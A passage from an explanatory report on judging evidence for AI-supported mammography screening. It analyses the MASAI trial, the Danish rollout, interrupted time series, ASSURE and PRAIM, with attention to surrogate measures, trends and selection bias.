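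Two earlier technologies show why a higher detection rate is not enough to show that screening improves outcomes. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* describes a study of conventional computer-aided detection, the software that marked mammograms before modern AI. The software raised detection by 34% for in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so, but it did not raise detection of invasive cancers. It also produced more false alarms. Tomosynthesis, which builds up a layered picture of the breast, finds more cancers than ordinary mammography, but researchers have not convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers.

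### The MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening. Lång and colleagues ran it at four sites in south-west Sweden, within the national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women, immediately after their mammograms, to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Only 172 of the women who came for screening declined to take part.

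In the AI arm, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms expected at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 and above, marks on suspicious areas. They were told to switch on the marks only after reading the image themselves, and to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled 39% of that group, so they did not follow the software blindly.

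The investigators planned a safety check after 80,000 women, because most mammograms in the AI arm had only one human reader. They could have stopped the trial if the cancer detection rate had dropped to 3 per 1,000, but the rate was 6.1 per 1,000 and the trial continued.

The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and the final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The ratios compare rates per woman.

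| | AI-supported (53,043 women) | Standard (52,872 women) | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| of which in situ | 68 | 45 | 1.51 (1.03–2.19) |
| of which stage 2 or higher | 73 | 76 | 0.96 (0.69–1.32) |
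| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |

The software cut the number of readings by 44%, and radiologists found 76 more cancers with almost no increase in false alarms. Hernström and colleagues argue that most of these additional cancers were worth finding. Fifty-three of the 76 were invasive, and most were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Radiologists found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, with the software and 6 without it. Each arm had three low-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to be overdiagnosed.

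Other details are less reassuring. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, which looks least aggressive under the microscope. Nine of the extra in situ cancers were of intermediate grade, and Hernström and colleagues accept that these could add to overdiagnosis.

Adding the interval cancers gives 420 cancers in the AI arm and 355 in the standard arm over about two years. Two randomised groups of this size should have had nearly the same number of tumours at the start, and chance would produce a gap as large as 65 only about once in fifty trials. Most of the surplus is probably tumours that women in the standard arm also had but did not yet know about. Some of those would be found at a later screen, which would mean the AI had detected such tumours earlier, while others would never be found.

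Later screening rounds could help distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis, since catching cancers early should lead to fewer cancers in the AI arm in the next round. The comparison works only if the standard arm continues with standard reading. If women in that arm also switch to AI, the software will find their harmless tumours too, and the AI arm's surplus of detected cancers will shrink whether or not it consisted of overdiagnosis. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce AI-supported reading.

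### Is "12% fewer interval cancers" a reduction?

The trial's primary endpoint was the interval cancer rate. Interval cancers tend to be aggressive, and some are tumours that a radiologist could have spotted at the previous screen. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science (*'A second set of eyes'*) that the rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality".

The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88, which is where the 12% comes from. But the difference was only 11 cancers. For rare events like these, the standard error of the difference between two counts is roughly the square root of their sum:

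√(82 + 93) ≈ 13

The gap is therefore smaller than one standard error. If the software had no effect, about four trials in ten would show a gap at least this large in either direction (the reported P value is 0.41). The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

Lång and colleagues designed MASAI mainly as a non-inferiority trial, to test whether the new method was worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. They set the margin at 20% more interval cancers because the AI method would save so much reading, and they listed superiority only as a secondary hypothesis. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, just inside the margin. The trial therefore established that radiologists could do 44% fewer readings without interval cancers rising by more than 20%, but not that interval cancers fell.

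Some coverage overstated the result. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wrote of "significant decreases" in interval cancers. Live Science called the trial the first demonstration that AI improves outcomes for patients with breast cancer. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez treated the 12% as a clinically relevant improvement, but noted that the trial had not evaluated long-term outcomes.

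Gommers and colleagues are more careful. They call the interval cancer rate non-inferior, and they base their conclusion that screening programmes may consider adopting the method on the whole pattern of results. The AI arm had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than 20 mm (38 against 48) or not luminal A, the subtype with the best prognosis (43 against 59). Specificity was 98.5% in both arms.

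That is a reasonable conclusion for a programme short of radiologists, which needs only to know that AI-supported reading is not appreciably worse. The data also lean towards a real benefit, and someone who began with no opinion should now put the odds of at least some reduction in interval cancers at roughly four to one. The subgroup figures add less evidence than they seem to, because one cancer can be counted as invasive, large and aggressive. The largest difference, 16 fewer cancers of the less favourable subtypes, is only 1.6 standard errors, and chance would produce one that large in about one in nine trials.

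Better reading could not have prevented most interval cancers. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reports a review of 46 interval cancers in which radiologists judged that 17% had been missed and 41% had shown nothing. If 20–30% of the 93 interval cancers in the standard arm were visible, better reading could have caught about 19 to 28 of them. A true 12% reduction would mean catching around half of those, which is plausible, but a much larger reduction would not be.

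### Why a rate is better evidence than a ratio

One result in the final report did reach statistical significance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it (P = 0.031). In a screening trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

AI-supported: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

Standard: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

It is tempting to read this as proof that the software reduced missed cancers. But suppose the AI arm had also had 93 interval cancers, so that the software had prevented none. Sensitivity would still have risen:

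338 / (338 + 93) = 78.4%

Of the 6.7-point rise in sensitivity, 4.6 points come from finding more cancers at screening and only about two from having fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity would have risen by the same amount if all 76 extra cancers had been harmless.

The interval cancer ratio (interval cancers as a share of all cancers) has the same weakness because it equals 100% minus sensitivity. It was 19.5% with AI and 26.2% without, and it would have fallen to 21.6% even if the software had prevented no interval cancers. The interval cancer rate is the number of interval cancers divided by the number of women screened, which the software cannot change. If each arm had had 93 interval cancers, the rate would have been 1.8 per 1,000 in both.

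The same distinction matters for late-stage cancer. Rebolj and colleagues reviewed 57 randomised screening trials that reported both late-stage cancers and deaths. Screening's effect on the rate of late-stage cancer per person correlated fairly well with its effect on deaths (0.69 across all cancers and 0.79 for breast cancer, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Its effect on the share of diagnosed cancers that were late-stage correlated with its effect on deaths at only 0.30. Four of the trials illustrate the difference, with each figure given as the ratio of the screening arm to the comparison arm.

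| Trial | Late-stage cancers per person | Late-stage share of cancers | Deaths from the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAP, prostate, UK | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| DLCST, lung, Denmark | 1.12 | 0.59 | 1.03 |
| Two-County, breast, Sweden | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| UK Age, breast | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

In the first three trials the late-stage share fell by about 40%, but deaths fell clearly only in the Two-County trial, where the number of late-stage cancers per person also fell. In CAP, men in the screening arm had about 60% more prostate cancer diagnoses, which lowered the late-stage share without preventing any late-stage cancers.

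Sasieni and two colleagues, who all worked on that review, have since cautioned against relying on such correlations. They simulated trials in which screening affected deaths only through its effect on late-stage cancer, and others in which none of the effect on deaths came that way. The average correlation was 0.61 in the first case and 0.41 in the second, too close for a correlation from real trials to show which case applies. The better reason to prefer the late-stage cancer rate is that more diagnoses cannot improve it unless some of them prevent late-stage cancers.

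The published MASAI figures give a rough version of this measure. The AI arm had 82 cancers larger than 20 mm (44 found at screening and 38 in the interval afterwards), and the standard arm had 96 (48 and 48). That is 15% fewer in the AI arm, with a 95% confidence interval from about 37% fewer to 14% more. The difference is in the same direction as the difference in interval cancer rates and is just as uncertain. The count also leaves out the next screening round, when tumours missed in the standard arm may be found at a larger size.

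### How large a trial would settle it

Suppose that AI truly lowers the interval cancer rate from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000. For a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual significance level, the number of women in each arm must be about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.00176 and p₂ is 0.00155. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a true effect. The first term is 7.85, the square bracket is 0.0033, and the squared difference is 0.000000044, which gives roughly 590,000 women per arm, or nearly 1.2 million in all.

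MASAI had about 53,000 participants per arm. If the true reduction were exactly 12%, a trial of that size would show a significant difference only about one time in eight, so the non-significant result is also weak evidence against a reduction.

England has begun recruiting for a larger trial, EDITH, of nearly 700,000 women (The Cancer Letter, *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*, 2026; CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). If half of them had AI reading and half had standard reading, and the Swedish rates applied, the trial would have slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The real chance should be higher because England screens women every three years, which leaves more time for interval cancers to appear.

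Deaths are rarer still and take longer to occur. *Late-Stage Outcomes* includes a Finnish trial of Papnet, an early neural-network system that helped laboratory staff read cervical smears. The trial began in 1999 and covered 520,312 women. After an average of 6.3 years, the ratio of cervical cancer deaths with Papnet to deaths without it was 1.11, with a confidence interval from 0.62 to 1.92. The data were therefore compatible with anything from 38% fewer deaths to 92% more.

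Investigators use surrogates because a trial is often more likely to detect an effect on them than on deaths. In simulations by Sasieni and colleagues, trials of effective breast screening produced a significant result for deaths 24% of the time and for advanced cancer 74% of the time. Trials need fewer women to detect larger effects. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes ScreenTrustMRI, a trial in which AI identified women at high risk despite a negative mammogram. Those who then had an MRI scan had a rate of "early detection failure" more than five times lower. A difference that large is easy to detect, but how many prevented deaths it implies depends on what counts as a failure.

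Investigators can also use a surrogate to make an explicit forecast and check it later. *Randomised controlled trial of mammographic screening in women from age 40* used tumour characteristics in the UK Age trial to predict 10–11% fewer breast cancer deaths after ten years. Rebolj and colleagues record a 12% reduction at a median follow-up of 17.7 years. The forecast was close, but even with 160,921 women the confidence interval ran from 26% fewer deaths to 4% more, so this was not a strict test.

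### Ranking the measures

The false positive rate is a direct measure of harm, because a woman recalled for a cancer she does not have goes through worry and further tests. The other measures are ranked below, from most to least informative about whether women avoid dying of breast cancer.

1. Breast cancer deaths per 1,000 women randomised. This is the outcome itself, and neither lead time nor overdiagnosis can improve it. MASAI has not reported it.

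2. Late-stage cancers per 1,000 women, counted from the first screen through the next round. Stage has a strong causal link to death from breast cancer, and finding harmless tumours does not lower the count. The measure still depends on women with earlier diagnoses getting timely treatment that works.

3. Interval cancers per 1,000 women screened. Extra detection cannot lower this rate unless it catches tumours that would soon have caused symptoms. It ranks below late-stage cancer because many interval cancers are curable, and because it misses tumours that go on growing until the next screen.

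4. Cancers found at screening, broken down by size, grade and subtype. A rise in small, aggressive tumours is a good sign, and a rise confined to low-grade ones is a warning. Neither shows how many women would otherwise have had advanced disease.

5. Sensitivity, or the interval cancer ratio. Both take missed cancers into account, but either can improve through overdiagnosis alone.

6. The overall cancer detection rate. This counts harmless and dangerous tumours alike, and better detection need not mean fewer misses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared MASAI's version of Transpara with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but to no more of the interval cancers (44.5% against 45.0%). The gain also depends on how a programme uses the software. *Ten Years of Artificial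 Intelligence in Screening Mammography* sets MASAI's 29% beside a 4% gain in ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists.

7. The number of readings. This is a process metric, and a programme could halve it by reading carelessly. It becomes a benefit once one of the first three measures has shown that women do no worse.

8. Survival after diagnosis among women with screen-detected cancer. It comes last because lead time, length bias and overdiagnosis all push it up, so it can improve a great deal when no woman lives a day longer.

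## Would things have improved anyway?

A good measure can improve for reasons unrelated to AI. The simplest evaluation, a before-and-after comparison, subtracts the result before a service adopted the system from the result afterward and credits the system with the difference. This is easy to do because most services already hold the records. But it treats the earlier period as the counterfactual, so it goes wrong whenever results would have changed without the system.

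### Why the earlier period may be a poor guide

An underlying trend can look like a benefit, as with late-stage lung cancer, but it can also hide one. If waiting times are growing by two days a year, software that cuts them by two days will appear to have had no effect after a year.

Unusually high or low results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose 100 hospitals each recall 2.5% of screened women in the long run, but temporary conditions push each hospital's rate to either 2.1% or 2.9% every year, with equal odds. Managers at the 50 hospitals that had a bad year buy software that does nothing. The next year, about 25 of these hospitals have another bad year and 25 have a good one, so their average is about 2.5%. The software appears to have cut recall by 0.4 points, or 14%. The risk of this error is greatest when a bad year prompts the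 purchase.

A large number of patients makes the rate for a given year precise, but the year can still be unusual because of temporary staff, a new protocol or a backlog.

Services also tend to change several things at once, as the Scottish chest X-ray service did when it added a radiologist along with its software.

### The Danish rollout

The Capital Region of Denmark, which includes Copenhagen, invites women aged 50 to 69 for a mammogram every two years, and two radiologists used to read each one. On 18 November 2021 the programme introduced Transpara, the software that MASAI also used. A single radiologist then read the mammograms that the software scored as likely normal (up to 5 out of 10 at first, and up to 7 from 3 May 2022), and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help.

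*Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024) compared women screened in the 13 months before AI was introduced with women screened in the 11 months after.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Recall rate | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| False positives | 2.39% | 1.63% |
| Cancer detection rate | 0.70% | 0.82% |
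| Invasive share of cancers found | 84.9% | 79.6% |
| Invasive cancers of 1 cm or less | 36.6% | 44.9% |
| Median gap since the previous screen | 845 days | 993 days |

The radiologists also did 33.5% fewer readings. The University of Copenhagen credited AI with the extra detection in the title of its news release, *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital*.

The figure for readings saved is sound because we know how many the old rules would have required. The 58,246 women would have needed two readings each, or 116,492 in all, and the new rules saved 38,977 of them. Unlike the other results, this figure does not depend on whether the earlier year was unusual.

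### An unusually high recall rate

The 3.09% recall rate was high for the region. RKKP's *Dansk Kvalitetsdatabase for Mammografiscreening Årsrapport 2024* (2024), the annual report of Denmark's national screening register, gives the Capital Region's recall rate as 2.2% in the fifth screening round and 2.5% in the sixth, which ended in September 2020. The national rate was 2.4% in the fifth, sixth and seventh rounds.

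Recall with AI was the same as in the sixth round, the one before the comparison began, so the software's apparent reduction of about six recalls per 1,000 women depends on using the 3.09% rate as the baseline.

Chance cannot explain the high figure of 3.09%, since its standard error is only 0.07 points. Something raised recalls in 2020–21, but we cannot tell what from the published figures. The region gave priority to women who had already had breast cancer, according to *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*, a presentation by the head of the programme (Vejborg, 2026). This does not explain the fall, because these women made up nearly the same share before AI (4.6%) as with it (4.7%).

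The best evidence that the software reduced recalls comes from the change of cutoff. The recall rate was 2.72% from the launch to May 2022 and 2.29% for the rest of the year. If single reading with AI led to fewer recalls, we would expect this second drop, because the new cutoff put more women in the single-reading group. But the rate could also have fallen this way if it was drifting back to normal over the same months, and 2.29% is only slightly below the sixth round's rate.

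Recall rates can also change this much for other reasons. In neighbouring Region Zealand, recall fell from 2.5% in 2020 to 1.8% in 2021, and RKKP does not link the fall to AI. The register's steering group saw a possible connection between the fall and two unfavourable changes in the region, a smaller share of cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes and a rise in interval cancers.

The doubt about recalls affects the workload claim too. Vejborg estimates that assessing one recalled woman takes as much work as 30 to 50 readings. Per 100 women, the software saved 67 readings. If it also prevented 0.63 recalls, that saved as much work as another 19 to 32 readings. Between a fifth and a third of the total saving would then depend on whether recall would have stayed at 3.09% without the software.

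### Longer gaps between screens

Screening finds the tumours that have become visible since the last mammogram, so a longer gap between mammograms means there are more to find. The median gap grew by 148 days, or 17.5%, and detection rose by 18%.

The two percentages should not match exactly, because some tumours cause symptoms before the next screen and drop out of the count. Suppose tumours become visible at a steady rate and stay visible without symptoms for an average of m years. If these periods follow an exponential distribution, the number waiting to be found after a gap of T years is proportional to

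1 − e^(−T/m)

With m = 3, lengthening the gap from 2.31 to 2.72 years raises this from 0.54 to 0.60, an 11% rise. If no tumour caused symptoms before the next screen, the rise would be 17.5%. The longer gap could therefore account for more than half of the extra detection, and possibly nearly all of it. If it accounts for an 11% rise, the remaining increase is about 0.5 cancers per 1,000 women, roughly one standard error.

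The gap grew because the region was changing more than its use of AI. RKKP reports that the region merged the breast radiology of two hospitals, moved and rebuilt the department, and introduced AI. The share of women invited back on time fell from 95.6% in the sixth round to 13.1% in the seventh.

The gap does not easily explain why the share of tumours measuring 1 cm or less rose, since tumours that have had longer to grow should be larger. RKKP's unaudited yearly tables suggest that the share might have risen anyway. Between 2021 and 2022 it rose from 38.6% to 42.0% in the Capital Region and from 35.0% to 38.3% in the other four regions combined.

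### The comparison within equal gaps

Lauritzen and colleagues responded to the problem by comparing detection among women with similar gaps. Vejborg, one of the co-authors, presents the results:

| Gap since previous screen | Cancers found per 1,000 women before AI (95% confidence interval) | Cancers found per 1,000 women with AI (95% confidence interval) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24–28 months | 7.3 (6.3 to 8.4) | 10.3 (4.5 to 16.1) | +3.0 |
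| 28–32 months | 6.4 (5.3 to 7.5) | 9.6 (7.7 to 11.5) | +3.2 |
| 32–36 months | 6.6 (0.8 to 12.5) | 7.7 (6.8 to 8.7) | +1.1 |

Detection was higher with AI in every band, though the difference was statistically significant only in the middle band (P = 0.002). A weighted average of the three differences is about 3.0 cancers per 1,000 women, with a standard error of 1.0, so the longer gap is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

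However, the result comes almost entirely from the middle band. The widths of the confidence intervals imply that the shortest band has about 25,000 women from before AI but only 1,200 with it, while the longest has about 700 from before AI and 32,000 with it. The two groups differ even in the middle band, which contains the women from the earlier period who had longer gaps and roughly the quarter of women from the AI period who had the shortest gaps. Women whom the programme invited sooner than most may have differed in their risk of cancer.

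The numbers also suggest that this happened. Detection should rise with the gap, but in both columns it is highest in the shortest band. And if the gap were the only distortion, making it equal should have shrunk the difference between the periods, but the difference more than doubled, from 1.3 per 1,000 overall to 3.0. Something else that affects detection must have varied along with the gap. The reply makes it more likely that AI raised detection, as MASAI also found, but does not show by how much.

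Dividing cancers by women screened in RKKP's yearly tables gives a detection rate of 0.66% in 2020, 0.83% in 2021 and 0.82% in 2022. The software was in use for only the last six weeks of 2021, so most of the rise may have happened before it was introduced. These figures deserve less weight than the published study, because they include some older women who had already had breast cancer and are hard to reconcile with the 0.70% that Lauritzen and colleagues report for nearly the same months.

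The same before-and-after comparison can also make the software look harmful. In 2021, 65.8% of women in the region received their results within ten working days. In 2022, only 25.7% did, even though each woman required a third fewer readings. The merger and the backlog are more likely causes, since the region screened 75,000 women in 2022, up from 51,500 the year before. Anyone who credits AI with the extra cancers detected, based only on their timing, would also have to blame it for the late results.

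### What the later comparison adds

A later abstract by Lauritzen covers 270,974 women, 156,151 of them screened with AI. The interval cancer ratio was 26.7% with AI and 30.3% before it (P = 0.049). The cancer detection rate was 7.8 per 1,000 with AI and 6.5 before.

These figures allow a rough calculation of the interval cancer rate:

With AI: 7.8 × 26.7 / 73.3 = 2.84 per 1,000 women

Before AI: 6.5 × 30.3 / 69.7 = 2.83 per 1,000 women

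The rate did not change, so the ratio improved only because screening found more cancers, which longer gaps between screenings would also cause. This calculation assumes that both sets of figures describe the same women. The abstract also reports that the cancers found with AI were more often luminal A, a less dangerous subtype.

These data do not show that AI prevented interval cancers, but they are mildly reassuring about safety. Most mammograms went to one radiologist instead of two, and the rate of interval cancers did not rise. But this is a before-and-after comparison, so an underlying fall in interval cancers could have hidden some harm.

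### Interrupted time series

An evaluator with results from many earlier dates can do better than comparing two averages. An interrupted time series uses the earlier results to estimate a trend, extends that trend past the introduction of the system, and measures how far the later results depart from it. The standard regression is

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − T)Dₜ + εₜ

Yₜ is the result at time t, such as the recall rate in a given month. T is the time of the switch, and Dₜ is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. The coefficients mean the following:

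- β₀ is the level at the start.
- β₁ is the slope before the switch, which is the secular trend.
- β₂ is the sudden change in level at the switch.
- β₃ is the change in slope after it.

The last term, εₜ, is the scatter around the line. The counterfactual at time t is β₀ + β₁t, so the estimated effect is β₂ + β₃(t − T), which can grow, shrink or change sign over time.

The method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued in a straight line, that the service kept recording the result in the same way, and that the kind of people it served changed only gradually. It also assumes that nothing else that affects the result changed at the time of the switch. Neighbouring points often resemble each other, which makes ordinary regression understate the uncertainty, so analysts usually correct for this.

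Two earlier points are not enough, because a line always passes through two points exactly and leaves no way to judge the scatter. Three is the bare minimum. With n equally spaced earlier points, and independent scatter with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the trend projected to the first point after the switch is

σ × √[(4n + 2) / (n(n − 1))]

An analyst can estimate what would have happened without the AI system by projecting the pre-deployment trend forward, but the projection is imprecise when there are few earlier data points. For a straight-line trend with independent noise of standard deviation σ, the standard error of the projected trend one period ahead is 1.5σ with three points, 0.8σ with eight and 0.4σ with 24. Projections further ahead are less certain. Rules of thumb for the minimum vary from three points on each side of deployment to eight or more, and monthly data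 should cover at least two years so that the analyst can recognise seasonal patterns.

The three Danish recall rates from before AI are too few to tell whether the software reduced recall. They were 2.2% in the fifth round, 2.5% in the sixth, and 3.1% in the period just before AI. A straight line fitted to them predicts about 3.5% for the next period, in which case the software cut the rate by about one percentage point. If the 3.1% was a temporary peak, the prediction is about 2.5% and the software had no effect.

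More data points from earlier years would help to choose between these predictions, but they would not separate the software's effect from that of other changes made in the region at the same time. If a hospital merges two departments in the same months as it installs software, β₂ measures the combined effect of both.

### From film to digital mammography

*The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography* (Farber, Houssami and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to an earlier change in breast screening, using 2.7 million screens from the Australian state of New South Wales. The programme moved from film to digital images between 2006 and 2010, and the researchers treated 2009 as the year of the switch.

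Interval cancers were 2.56 per 1,000 screens with film and 2.84 with digital, a crude rise of 0.27 before rounding. The time series gave a sudden rise of 0.75, almost three times as large. The earlier trend hardly explains the difference, since it was only 0.01 per 1,000 a year. The explanation is that the 0.75 applies to the moment of the switch, after which the rate declined by 0.13 a year relative to the old trend. The coefficients give these interval cancer rates per 1,000 screens:

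| Year | Projected without the switch | Fitted with the switch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2.59 | 3.34 | +0.75 |
| 2012 | 2.62 | 2.98 | +0.36 |
| 2015 | 2.65 | 2.62 | −0.03 |

The programme did more digital screens in the later years, when the difference was small. Weighting each year's difference by its number of digital screens gives an average of about 0.26, close to the crude figure of 0.27. The two results are consistent because the 0.27 roughly describes the whole digital period, while the 0.75 describes its beginning.

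The trend matters more for the cancers found at screening. Detection was 4.86 per 1,000 with film and 6.11 with digital, a crude rise of 1.24. The average digital screen was about eight years after the average film screen, and detection was already growing by 0.05 a year, so about 0.4 of the rise would have happened anyway. Detection rose by only 0.07 immediately at the switch, with 0.28 more in situ cancers and 0.21 fewer invasive ones, and then grew by a further 0.18 a year.

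Farber and colleagues conclude that the new technology found more cancers without reducing interval cancers, and that some of the extra cancers may have been overdiagnosed. Their table of coefficients has no confidence intervals. Given the number of screens each year, the standard error from chance alone would be roughly 0.15, so the jump of 0.75 is unlikely to be noise.

The apparent effect of digital images may still have another cause. The researchers left out 921,000 screens, mostly from 2005 to 2012, that used computed radiography, an intermediate technology. The number of screens in the analysis dropped from 287,000 in 2002 to 123,000 in 2011, then recovered to 275,000 in 2015. If the excluded clinics served women with a different risk of cancer, the mix of women changed around the switch, and that change would appear in the regression as an effect of digital images. Farber and colleagues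 acknowledge that the method allows for slow changes, such as an ageing population, but may miss rapid ones.

### ASSURE: a large study with two periods

*Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) reports on ASSURE, an American study of 579,583 mammograms from 109 sites in four states. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. The sites introduced DeepHealth software that marks suspicious areas, and added a second check. If the software gave a high score but the radiologist had not recalled the woman, a breast specialist also looked at the images. This happened for 8% of mammograms.

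The comparison group is the same sites in an earlier period, from September 2021 to 19 May 2022. The AI period ran from August to December 2022. The researchers left out about two months before it, while radiologists got used to the system. The cancer detection rate rose from 4.59 to 5.58 per 1,000, an increase of 21.6% (95% confidence interval 12.9% to 31.0%). The recall rate rose from 10.6% to 11.1%.

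The study's design rules out some of the obvious explanations. It includes only radiologists who read a minimum number of mammograms in both periods, so a change of staff cannot account for the result. The women in the two periods were similar in age, race and breast density, and there was still an increase of 1.29 cancers per 1,000 after adjusting for these factors. With 1,702 cancers in the first period and 1,166 in the second, chance is very unlikely to explain the increase.

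But an analysis with only one earlier and one later period cannot estimate a trend. The periods also cover different parts of the year, and the researchers did not adjust for the time since each woman's last mammogram, which changed so much in Denmark. With nearly nine months of earlier data, they could have tested some of these possibilities. Comparing September–December 2021 with September–December 2022 would remove the effect of season, and comparing the first half of the earlier period with the second would show whether detection was already rising.

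The second check could provide evidence that does not depend on the earlier period. When a specialist reopens a case that the first radiologist cleared, and the woman turns out to have cancer, the first radiologist's decision shows what would have happened without the check. Counting these cases would give a minimum number of cancers found because of the check, provided radiologists did not become less careful once they knew someone might catch their mistakes.

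ASSURE therefore supports only the claim that the same radiologists found about one more cancer per 1,000 mammograms after the new workflow arrived, and that the workflow is a plausible cause. The study cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the extra specialist. It also cannot show whether women benefited, because the researchers did not have enough follow-up to report interval cancers or stage. Louis and colleagues calculate that the gain could mean 34,097 more cancers found each year across the United States. This estimate holds only if the workflow caused the whole increase and would have the same effect everywhere. All nine authors are employees, shareholders or consultants of DeepHealth.

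One might expect weak study designs to give larger effects than strong ones, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* finds some sign of this. Five non-randomised studies, including the Danish one, give a pooled rise in detection of 22% (95% confidence interval 8% to 37%). Three trials that were either randomised or paired, with software and radiologists reading the same women's mammograms, give a rise of 13% (interval −17% to 55%). The review treats the difference as the pattern that confounding would produce. That inference is weak, because the second interval contains the first and MASAI, the only randomised trial of the three, found a rise of 29%. The Danish records are a stronger reason for caution, because they show changes in recall and in the gap between screens that would have altered the results with or without AI.

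## Are the cases, users and sites with AI different to begin with?

An evaluator can avoid the trends that confused the Danish results by comparing people served with and without AI during the same months. But the two groups may have differed from the start if somebody chose which cases went through the system, which professionals used it, or which sites adopted it.

### Who gets the AI

Some American clinics let women pay extra to have AI analyse their mammograms. *Women Pay for AI to Boost Mammogram Findings* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes ten practices that screened 747,604 women in a year. More than a third chose to pay. Jampel, in *AI-Enhanced Breast Cancer Screening Improves Recall Imaging, Diagnosis Rates*, reports that radiologists found 5.95 cancers per 1,000 women who paid, 43% higher than the 4.15 per 1,000 among those who did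 not.

AuntMinnie's *Study shows women will pay for AI breast cancer screening exam* reports that the investigators attributed a 21% increase to the AI programme and the other 22% to higher-risk women enrolling more often. About half the gap between women who enrolled and those who did not would therefore have existed without the software. That share could be larger, because a woman may pay for reasons that her records do not show, such as a lump she has just noticed. Some women who paid also had a second radiologist review their mammograms, so the 21% is not the effect of the software alone.

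Professionals who volunteer to use a new tool may be more skilled than their colleagues, or just more enthusiastic. They may also use it only for certain tasks, as software developers do with AI assistants.

Sites differ too. If the first English trusts to use their AI Diagnostic Fund tools reported X-rays faster than the rest, one reason could be that a trust with enough staff to install software on time also has enough staff to report X-rays on time. The bias can also go the other way if hospitals buy software because they have a backlog. Hospitals whose rollouts went well also have more reason to write about them. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* lists selective publication and radiologists' self-selection among the reasons to distrust the non-randomised studies, and rates the certainty of their evidence as very low.

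### PRAIM: radiologists who chose exam by exam

PRAIM, the largest of these studies, covered 461,818 women at 12 sites in the German screening programme from July 2021 to February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection*). In Germany two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman.

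The sites had software from the Berlin company Vara. The software analysed every mammogram and tagged the least suspicious ones, about 57%, as "normal". It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist cleared one of these, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

The 119 radiologists chose for each exam whether to report in Vara's viewer or in their usual software. An exam went into the AI group if at least one of its readers used Vara's viewer, and into the control group if neither did. The AI group had 260,739 exams, and both readers used the viewer for only 107,769 of them. The control group had 201,079 exams.

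During data collection, the investigators learned from radiologists and the vendor that some radiologists were choosing the viewer according to the tag, which they could already see in the worklist. They read the "normal" exams quickly in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together, and because the consensus conference ran more smoothly if everyone had marked the images in the same program.

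In the AI group, 59.4% of exams had the "normal" tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group. The control group therefore had a larger share of exams likely to contain cancer, which made the software look less useful than it was. Eisemann and colleagues called the selection bias "severe" and replaced their planned analysis with one that adjusts for it.

| | AI group, crude | Control group, crude | AI group, adjusted | Control group, adjusted | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
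|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5% to +1.7%) |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (+5.7% to +30.8%) |
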